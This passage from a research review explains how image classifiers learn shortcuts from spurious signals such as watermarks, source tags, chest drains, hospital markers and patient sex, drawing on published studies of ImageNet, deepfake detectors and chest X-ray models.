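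These figures are weaker evidence of a fault in training than they seem. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so a classifier that followed Bayes' rule would have relied on colour whenever the two disagreed and scored 10% on the test. The network trained normally scored slightly higher. The penalty worked by making the network use colour less than the training data justified. The penalised network still used colour, since both networks scored 9.4% on test images that had colour but no digit.

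Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is reliable, ignoring weaker ones protects a network from memorising accidental details of the training images.

### Is the data or the learning method at fault?

*Gradient Starvation* repeats a thought experiment about a network learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can reach zero loss on the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. If it only learns to follow the arrows, one could blame the data for containing them or the training method for leaving the information about chess unused.

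The hospital example supports blaming the data, since any method that successfully minimised the loss would use the mark. Chest drains provide a real case. Kina and Petersen trained a standard network on their X-rays with the 75% to 25% drain split, and its AUROC was 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on misaligned ones. Despite this large gap, a rough estimate suggests that the network relied on drains no more than Bayes' rule justifies, which is to change the odds by a factor of only 3. Recalibrating the classifier brought both figures to 0.73, which suggests that its evidence from the lungs was fairly weak. If that evidence follows a bell curve among both diseased and healthy patients, a classifier that combined it perfectly with the drain would score about 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.12 on misaligned ones.

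Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, put the effect of unbalanced data into a formula. They studied linear networks, which only add up weighted inputs, on images that fall into clusters. One of their test sets has the proportions of the hospital example, with a small patch on 95% of one category of digits and 5% of the other. They prove that a linear network learns the features of large clusters fastest, and that these features keep more influence after training ends. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, every cluster has the same scatter $\sigma^2$, and training minimises the squared error, the feature of cluster $k$ gets a weight of size

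$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of all images and $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero. In the hospital example, marked diseased films make up 47.5% of the collection and unmarked diseased films 2.5%. If both distances and the scatter are 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a thirteenfold difference. If the scatter is only 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96. The imbalance therefore matters when images in the same cluster vary, as real images do. Since the formula describes the best linear function for the data, a different search procedure would not avoid the problem.

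The best evidence that the learning method itself can make a model rely on spurious signals comes from Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always gave the correct label. Another matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. By Bayes' rule, the best classifier uses only the perfect signal. The model scored 100% in training but under 40% on a test in which the imperfect signal matched the label only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help.

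They explain this by the margin, which is how far the model's output lies on the correct side of the boundary. The logarithmic loss keeps falling as margins grow, and earlier proofs show that training then approaches the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A signal ten times as large needs only a small weight, so the model can use it for the 90% of examples it fits and memorise the random noise in the remaining 10%. This takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the perfect signal.

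When the researchers changed the loss so that it rose again once a margin passed a set level, the same kind of model on the same kind of data reached nearly perfect test accuracy. On photographs from CelebA, the change raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, depending on the version of the loss. Even with the ordinary loss, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points across different learning rates and penalties on large weights. The data cannot account for the difference, because the images were the same each time.

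In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from images without task labels, and they also mainly blame the learning method for spurious signals. They found that the pretrained model CLIP judged two pictures of garbage trucks similar because of a printed logo, while two models trained by other methods used the trucks themselves. CLIP had also learned from different images, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

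Their test of a simple detector for factory defects gives clearer evidence. The detector measures how far a new picture's pixels are from those in pictures of flawless products. After a harmless change in how software resized the pictures, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had relied on fine pixel detail that the new resizing removed. Changing only the distance formula, while keeping the same pictures of flawless products, made the detector more or less vulnerable.

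The results of Lim and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Puli and colleagues. Lim and colleagues prove that controlling the margin with a very strong penalty leads to the same boundary as training on squared error, and that this boundary still depends on the shortcut. They conclude that the pursuit of large margins is not the only cause of this dependence. But their clusters scatter in every direction, so the genuine signal is noisy and the shortcut can improve predictions. It cannot do so in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, where the genuine signal has no noise. The shortcut's usefulness under noise also explains why Hermann and colleagues found little excess reliance in linear networks. They measured reliance beyond what the best classifier would show, while the formula from Lim and colleagues describes the reliance of the best linear function itself.

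Whether the fault lies in the learning or the data depends largely on how well the genuine signal determines the label. Hair colour almost always settles whether a person is blond, so a network that uses gender instead has learned badly from adequate data. The data still contribute, because gender would not help if blond hair were equally common in men and women. A small pneumothorax can be faint on an X-ray, so a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition, adds real information about the label in the training collection.

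The distinction affects whether collecting more images of the same kind would help. The proof by Puli and colleagues applies only when exceptions to the shortcut are few compared with the number of input values, because the model has to memorise those exceptions from noise. More images would bring more exceptions and make memorising them harder. In the hospital example, the unmarked patient's predicted probability would still be 17% after a million more films from the same source.

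## Watermarks and printed text in training images

Many training collections contain pictures with text printed over them, such as photographers' credits, website addresses, and sellers' contact details. This text becomes a spurious signal when one source supplies many of the pictures in a category.

### The source tag on horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture. The other was a pretrained neural network that they trained further on the same photographs. Both did very well on the test images, including those of horses.

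The neural network's attribution map for "horse" highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner of the picture. That corner contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags before.

An attribution map does not prove that a classifier relies on the highlighted pixels, so the researchers also edited pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, but the neural network's score barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from the correct "car" to "horse".

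A tag on a fifth of the horse pictures can have this much influence if it is rare elsewhere. Suppose it appears on 20% of horse pictures and 0.1% of the others (the second figure is invented). By Bayes' rule, a visible tag multiplies the odds of a horse by 200, while a missing tag divides them by only 1.25. A classifier that followed Bayes' rule would therefore mistake some tagged pictures of other things for horses, but a missing tag would rarely cause it to miss a horse.

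When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher vector classifier's attribution maps by similarity, they found four strategies for recognising a horse. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. A third relied on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings, and the fourth relied on the horse and rider. Because of this fourth strategy, their prediction that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real-world pictures may be too pessimistic.

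The neural network used blue borders to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the missing borders, and on aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue. The network's output changed considerably when the researchers filled the borders differently.

### Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's cartons

ImageNet is a much larger collection, and one of the 1,000 categories in its standard version is "carton", meaning a cardboard box. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many carton training pictures have a Chinese watermark across the centre. The text names carton factories or their contact people, so the researchers suspect that the link between cartons and watermarks already existed on the web. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that carton pictures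 also often have a web address or a timestamp in the bottom right corner. Removing the central text would therefore leave other text that a network could use.

None of the 50 carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the watermark. The reason is unclear, but it is unlikely to be chance. If a tenth of all carton pictures had the watermark and the pictures were split at random, the probability of drawing 50 unmarked ones would be about 0.5%.

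ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 48% of the validation images of cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images. The held-out test did reveal a problem in this case, but the low score could also have meant that cartons are hard to recognise, and nothing about it suggested that watermarks were involved.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-W by laying semi-transparent text over the centre of every validation picture. The text repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut". It differed from the factory names in the training pictures, but it still affected the models' predictions. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The table shows results for some of the other models they tested. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into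 patches and compares them.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion captioned web pictures | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

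The models that Li and colleagues list lost an average of 10.7 points overall and gained an average of 26.7 points on cartons. ViT-B/32 was trained on the same images as ResNet-50 and was almost as accurate, but lost only a third as much, so the network's design again made a difference. Larger models lost less overall, but a model with a small overall loss can still have a shortcut that affects one category. MAE lost only 3.5 points overall but gained 30 points on cartons.

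CLIP learned to match web pictures with their captions and was not trained on ImageNet's labels. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the category names. It also relied on the watermark, even though this version was trained on billions more pictures. This is probably because those pictures came from LAION, which, like ImageNet, was collected from the web and contains watermarked cartons.

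False "carton" predictions explain only part of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose only from 0.07% to about 7.6%. The text may also have obscured some objects or raised the probability of other categories.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found many other categories that respond to added text. They copied 998 ImageNet pictures and added seven random Chinese characters to each copy at a random position. They then tested 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each network has 1,000 outputs, one per category. For each output, they calculated an AUROC, which here is the chance that the output is higher for a random marked picture than for a random unmarked one. They repeated the test with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits.

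Chinese characters had the strongest effect. The categories that responded most to the other scripts included "web site" and "book jacket", which normally contain text. Those that responded to Chinese included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection with Chinese text. The outputs for some categories reliably fell when Chinese text appeared, so its absence counted as evidence for them.

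In GoogLeNet, one of the 20 networks, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were highly sensitive to Chinese text. The network's final answer is the category with the highest output, so a watermark can reliably raise one of these outputs without changing the answer.

### How pretrained models pass on the flaw

Few developers train a large network from nothing. They usually take a pretrained model, which converts a picture $x$ into a list of numbers called features, $h_1(x), h_2(x)$ and so on. They can leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a new final layer, which computes a score for each new category $k$:

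$$s_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, h_j(x)$$

The new training pictures determine the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constants $b_k$. If a watermark changes feature $j$ by $\Delta h_j$, it changes the score by $\sum_j w_{kj}\,\Delta h_j$.

This change can be large even if the new pictures contain no watermarks. Suppose a feature responds to both Chinese text and the straight edges of boxes. Training a furniture classifier may put a large weight on that feature because edges help identify cupboards. Chinese text on a later picture would then raise the score for "cupboard". If the new training pictures do contain text that predicts the label, the pretrained model already has a way to detect it.

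Bykov and colleagues tested this with DenseNet-161, another network pretrained on ImageNet. They kept its weights fixed and trained a new final layer on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. The new outputs also responded to Chinese text. When the researchers left out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to it, the response fell considerably, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. This remedy takes little effort, but a developer has to know which kind of mark to look for.

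Kauffmann and colleagues studied the same problem in a medical setting. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), taken between 1992 and 2015, with 535 from a COVID-19 collection on GitHub. The NIH patients could not have had COVID-19, while the GitHub collection included patients with and without it. The researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 using features extracted from the X-rays by PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP.

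The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it. These figures imply that it correctly identified about 90% of the COVID-19 cases, so its main weakness was false positives.

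The false alarms alone do not show that text was responsible, because the two collections may also differ in equipment and image processing. To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used a type of attribution map that highlights what makes a model treat two images as similar. They found that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both images had text-like annotations. A classifier that relies on these annotations will struggle to separate patients in the GitHub collection who have COVID-19 from those who do not.

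A classifier trained on CLIP's features to distinguish eight of ImageNet's truck categories reached 85.0% accuracy. Inserting the same logo, of a kind found in some garbage truck pictures, into every test picture lowered accuracy to 80.5%. This loss is moderate, but only the added text differed between the two tests.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's sensitivity to its training task. During training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures and captions and learns to match each picture to its caption. Words in a picture often help with this. If a truck has a company's name on its side and the caption includes that name, CLIP may find the right caption more easily from the name than from the truck's shape.

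### Why radiology reports had the opposite effect

Palepu and Beam found that a network relied less on inserted marks when it was trained on chest X-rays together with radiologists' written reports. They chose a symbol for each of five chest conditions and stamped the symbols onto the X-rays. In training, 81% of the X-rays had the symbols for the patient's conditions, 9% had the symbols for conditions the patient did not have, and 10% had no symbols.

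They trained two networks of the same design on these films. One learned from the five labels, and the other learned to match each film with its report, much as CLIP does with images and captions. They then trained both further on a small set of films without symbols, about 1% of another hospital collection, and tested them on 234 films labelled by three radiologists. The table gives the average AUROC over the five conditions.

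| Network | No symbols | Aligned symbols | Misaligned symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Trained on reports | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

With misaligned symbols, the network trained on reports still did better than guessing, although much worse than on films without symbols.

Learning from reports may not be the only reason the report-trained network did better. Before the extra training on clean films, Palepu and Beam tested it by comparing each film with typical reports for each condition. Its AUROC with misaligned symbols was only 0.165, so it had clearly learned the symbols too. The extra training raised its AUROC to 0.648, but raised the label-trained network's only from 0.001 to 0.012.

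The comparison was also uneven because the report-trained network received a new final layer before the extra training, while the other kept one that already used the symbols. Training on clean films does little to remove a network's reliance on symbols, because that reliance causes no errors when the symbols are absent. A fairer test would give both networks a new final layer.

Even so, the results do not contradict those of Kauffmann and colleagues. Matching pictures with text favours visible details that help predict the text. Web captions often repeat words printed on the picture, so CLIP learns to use printed words. Radiologists wrote their reports before the researchers added the symbols, so no report mentions one. The symbols still helped with matching because they indicated which conditions a report would mention. But a report may also describe where a shadow lies or how severe it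 is, which the symbols do not show, so learning anatomy would also help with matching. Palepu and Beam give a similar explanation, that detailed text weakens the spurious link that simple yes-or-no labels leave in place.

The two studies also use different baselines. Palepu and Beam show that a network trained with reports did better than one trained with labels when both learned from heavily marked films. They do not show that a model trained on web captions will ignore text on a hospital's X-rays.

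### Do newer image encoders resist text?

An image encoder is the part of a pretrained model that turns a picture into features. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared three widely used encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, in *SWORDBENCH*. CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures with captions, while DINOv2 learns from pictures alone. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its features. They then printed the name of one category on pictures of another, such as "husky" on a picture of a cat, choosing the combinations that did the most damage.

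CLIP and SigLIP were sensitive to the printed names, but DINOv2 was robust. Zaigrajew and colleagues offer only a general hypothesis, that SigLIP captures high-level meaning while DINOv2 is better at structural features. DINOv2's robustness also fits Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation for CLIP, since DINOv2 was not trained to match images with captions.

DINOv2 may not protect a developer from every watermark. A printed "husky" misleads CLIP because CLIP has learned what the word refers to, but ResNet-50 associated Chinese characters with cartons because they appeared together in training, without learning what the characters meant. Like DINOv2, ResNet-50 was trained without captions, so the absence of captions is not enough to prevent such associations. A final layer trained on DINOv2's features could still learn to rely on a hospital's stamp if the features encode the stamp and the stamp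 predicts the label.

The researchers also tried to remove the text's effect from SigLIP's features by finding a direction that corresponds to the text and subtracting it. For the word "husky" on images of cats, one method recovered about 96% of the lost accuracy. Another, a linear support vector machine, was much better at detecting the text but recovered only about 61%. A method that detects a watermark reliably may therefore be poor at removing its influence.

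### Watermarks that identify AI-generated content

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic content (*Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, 2026), and developers have proposed many invisible watermarks for this purpose. In an image, an invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect. If AI-generated images have a watermark and photographs do not, a detector of fakes trained on both could learn to recognise the watermark instead of other signs of generation.

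Müller and Debus demonstrated this for speech in *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026). They trained two identical detectors on the same real and synthetic recordings, but for one detector they added an inaudible watermark to all the synthetic recordings. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. Guessing gives 50%.

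| Recordings with a watermark in the test | Detector trained without watermarks | Detector trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The detector trained on watermarked fakes looked almost perfect when the test fakes were also watermarked. When they had no watermark, it missed 80% of them at its normal threshold, while the detector trained without watermarks missed 37%. It also flagged 58% of watermarked recordings of real speech as fake, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern. The detector trained without watermarks performed similarly across the tests, so the cause must be the training rather than damage that the watermark did to the sound.

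Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector on 100 real English recordings. It wrongly flagged 4 as fake without the watermark and 13 with it. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of synthetic speech with that watermark. The detector still caught nearly all unwatermarked fakes, so it must also have learned genuine signs of synthesis. In this product, the shortcut mainly harmed real speakers, because someone else could make their recordings look fake by adding the watermark.

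The closest evidence for video concerns visible marks. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested ten detectors of AI-generated video on unmarked real videos and on generated videos with the visible marks of commercial generators such as Sora 2. Erasing the marks lowered the detection rate for generated videos by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points, while erasing and filling in an unmarked area of the same size, as a control, lowered it by at most 2 points. Adding a Sora 2 mark to real videos increased false alarms in nine of the ten detectors, and the increase was statistically significant in eight.

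Some of this loss may occur because adding or removing the marks disturbs the measurements that detectors use, even if the detectors have not learned to link the marks with fakes. One of the ten detectors, D3, applies a fixed rule about motion and needs no training, so it cannot have learned that link. It still lost 6.6 points when the marks were removed and 7.5 when they were added to real videos.

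Studies of invisible watermarks have mostly found a different effect. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, added them to fake faces and tested detectors that had already been trained. The Xception detector caught 20.8% of the fakes without a watermark and 10.9% with one. EfficientNet's detection rate fell from 52.7% to 28.3% with a different watermark. The watermarks made fakes look real to the detectors, whereas a learned shortcut would make them easier to catch. Wu and colleagues think the watermark overlaps with the faint traces of forgery that detectors use. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust deepfake detector against deep image watermarking*, also report large losses from invisible watermarks and propose a detector design that holds up better against one of them.

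In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini uses SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to recognise its own images. Gemini was about 10% less accurate on faces with SynthID than on copies in which the researchers had disrupted the watermark, so there was no sign that Gemini used it as a shortcut. But the researchers made the copies by passing the images through a second image generator, which may have left traces that made the copies easier to identify as fake.

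Neither Wu and colleagues nor Salamon and colleagues ran the direct equivalent of the speech study, which would compare a detector trained on watermarked fakes and unmarked photographs with an identical one trained without watermarks. There is good reason to expect a similar result, because many invisible image watermarks are read by neural networks, which shows that a network can learn to extract the pattern. It is less certain that a detector would learn the pattern from "real" and "fake" labels alone, since the networks that read watermarks are trained specifically for that task.

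Müller and Debus recommend checking for watermarks separately from looking for signs of synthesis, because an attacker can remove a watermark from a fake or add one to a real recording. If nobody tampered with watermarks, a detector could reasonably treat one as excellent evidence that an image is AI-generated.

They also prevented the shortcut in speech detectors by training on the original recordings plus a watermarked copy of every recording, real or fake, so that the watermark no longer predicted the label. The error rate on recordings without watermarks fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarks. Adding a watermark to real speech changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point. In the video study, a similar change to the training data recovered only 3 to 4 points of the lost accuracy.

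## Marks, tubes and pen lines in medical images

Besides the patient's anatomy, a medical image can show which hospital took it, what treatment the patient has already had, and what a doctor suspected. Any of these can predict the diagnosis in a training collection. Most of the research is on chest X-rays, because hospitals have released several large collections of them.

### Marks of origin

Radiology technicians often place a metal token at the edge of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied how such differences affect a pneumonia classifier. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays,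 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on X-rays that were not in the training data. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training films | NIH test films | Mount Sinai test films | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test films |
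|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled films, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's films separately. Telling the hospitals apart raised its pooled score, because about 91% of all the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking the films by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

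The same network scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below 0.931 but higher than either network trained at a single hospital. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films, so this advantage could be due to chance. Pooling the hospitals therefore did not clearly make the classifier worse for new patients, but it did make the internal test results far too optimistic.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. It relied heavily on the metal tokens but could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the tokens would therefore leave many other clues, possibly from differences in equipment, image processing or file compression.

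To isolate the effect of the disease rates, the researchers assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every collection, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new films from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
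| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The further apart the rates were, the better the network did on films from the two training hospitals. All four unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, but each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient portable X-rays from emergency department ones with 100% accuracy. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% in those from the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only afterwards, when they looked through the X-rays.

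The journal version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), also reports calibration. If predicted probabilities are accurate, plotting observed disease rates against them gives a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 when a network trained at Mount Sinai made predictions for NIH patients, and 10.4 when a network trained at NIH made predictions for Mount Sinai patients. A doctor who trusted the probabilities would have greatly overestimated the risk in the first case and underestimated it in the second.

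### COVID-19 films from merged collections

At Mount Sinai and NIH, the hospital only partly predicted the diagnosis. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School.

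In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this method. Their first collection contained 112,120 NIH films of patients without COVID-19 and 408 films from a GitHub repository, whose contributors had gathered them from scientific publications and websites. Their second seemed safer because both its positive and negative films came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on the other.

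DeGrave and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new films from the same collection, but 0.76 and 0.70 on films from the other collection. The margin above guessing roughly halved, though the Allen School article describes this as a halving of accuracy. Choosing a single region had not solved the problem, perhaps because the Spanish positive and negative films still came from different repositories and periods.

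The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on outside films, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The second possible cause was a difference in what counted as a positive case, since published films tend to show obvious disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. Counting only Spanish films on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop.

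They also edited films directly, exchanging the left-right markers of one positive and one negative film. For the negative film, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. For the positive film, the odds fell by a factor of nearly 300, but the network still gave COVID-19 a probability of about 99%. Exchanging random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another negative film, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive films, raised the odds several hundredfold. These are single examples, but attribution maps for other films also highlighted markers, image edges and shoulders.

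DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either predicts COVID-19 in both places, an external test will not reveal a shortcut based on it.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* narrows the scope of the finding, using networks built to check whether image sharpness or contrast alone predicts the COVID-19 label. Each property predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but neither did in three collections that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positive films from one of the three, BIMCV. The results are compatible because the team paired those films with negatives from a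 different repository, and because sharpness and contrast are only two of many possible signals.

### Traces of treatment

Chest drains, unlike marker tokens, look much the same at every hospital, so testing a pneumothorax classifier on images from another hospital can easily miss its reliance on drains.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax X-ray in the test set showed a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays, so the overall figure mostly reflected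 performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

A gap of this kind does not by itself prove that a network uses drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for films with drains, and wrong labels lower the measured score. Doctors may also be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is easier to see. Later work makes both explanations insufficient:

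- *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, the classifier that the 2019 audit had used in a reproduced form. It performed poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when there was no drain, and notably better when there was one.
- *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a classifier gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to films with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Inaccurate labels for untreated patients would not explain why drains also raised the probability in patients without the disease.

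The drain gap also appeared in CheXpert, a second large collection, with 224,314 chest X-rays. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert and had two data science students label drains in some of its films. With 24,000 training films, the average AUROC on CheXpert was 0.847 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.767 for those without. The same networks scored 0.811 and 0.655 on NIH films. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 films raised all four scores but narrowed the gap only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on NIH.

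The 2019 numbers come from an old network, but several teams have now reproduced the pattern with different training films, annotators and models. It has the broadest support of the medical examples here.

### Traces of suspicion

Before removing a suspicious mole, a doctor may draw around it with a surgical pen or photograph it beside a ruler. Pen marks and rulers can therefore appear more often in images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, than in images of moles that did not look suspicious. Winkler and colleagues showed in 2019 that adding pen marks to skin images could reverse a network's classification, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues recount.

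By contrast, a classifier can learn to treat a coloured patch stuck to the skin as evidence against melanoma if one clinic uses such patches and supplies mostly images of harmless moles. The patch then shows which clinic the image came from, as a hospital's metal token does, although it looks like part of the examination.

A classifier that relies on pen marks relies partly on the judgement of the doctor who drew them. This can make it look accurate on a test set, but it doesn't help someone who photographs a mole before a doctor has seen it. If a clinic marks every mole before photographing it, the classifier may raise many false alarms.

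The marks of portable scanners on chest X-rays can also reflect how ill a patient is. In the pneumonia study, about 80% of the Mount Sinai films with a recorded scanner type were taken with portable scanners, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The signals that distinguished the hospitals therefore partly reflected how ill their patients were.

The patient's position is another clue. In an anterior-posterior view, the beam enters through the chest, and in a posterior-anterior view it enters through the back. Staff commonly use the anterior-posterior view for patients who cannot stand. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to make its output independent of the view. This classifier did better at an outside hospital than one trained in the usual way, which suggests the usual one had relied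 on the view to some extent.

### Age, sex and other patient attributes

Some signals are hard for a doctor to see even once pointed out. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to recognise patient attributes in three collections. One covered 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital, and the others were the large public collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

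The networks identified sex with an AUROC of 0.96 in the Michigan films and 1.00, after rounding, in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They identified whether a patient was above a cutoff age of about 60 with an AUROC of 0.72 in Michigan, 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert. In the Michigan films, networks also recognised obesity (0.91) and pacemakers (0.97). A pacemaker is plainly visible, but the researchers note that doctors find it hard to tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. Attribution maps highlighted breast tissue and shoulder blades for sex, and bones and joints for age.

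A network could predict from the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR whether a patient had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, with an AUROC of 0.70. It did not need a direct sign of insurance in the image, because age alone predicted Medicaid equally well and the network had probably estimated age from the bones.

Jabbour and colleagues turned sex into a spurious signal by selecting training films in which every patient with the disease was of one sex and every patient without it was of the other. In the test films, sex and diagnosis were unrelated. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of networks trained on films where sex and diagnosis were also unrelated.

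| Collection and diagnosis | Sex unrelated to diagnosis in training | Sex matched to diagnosis in training |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

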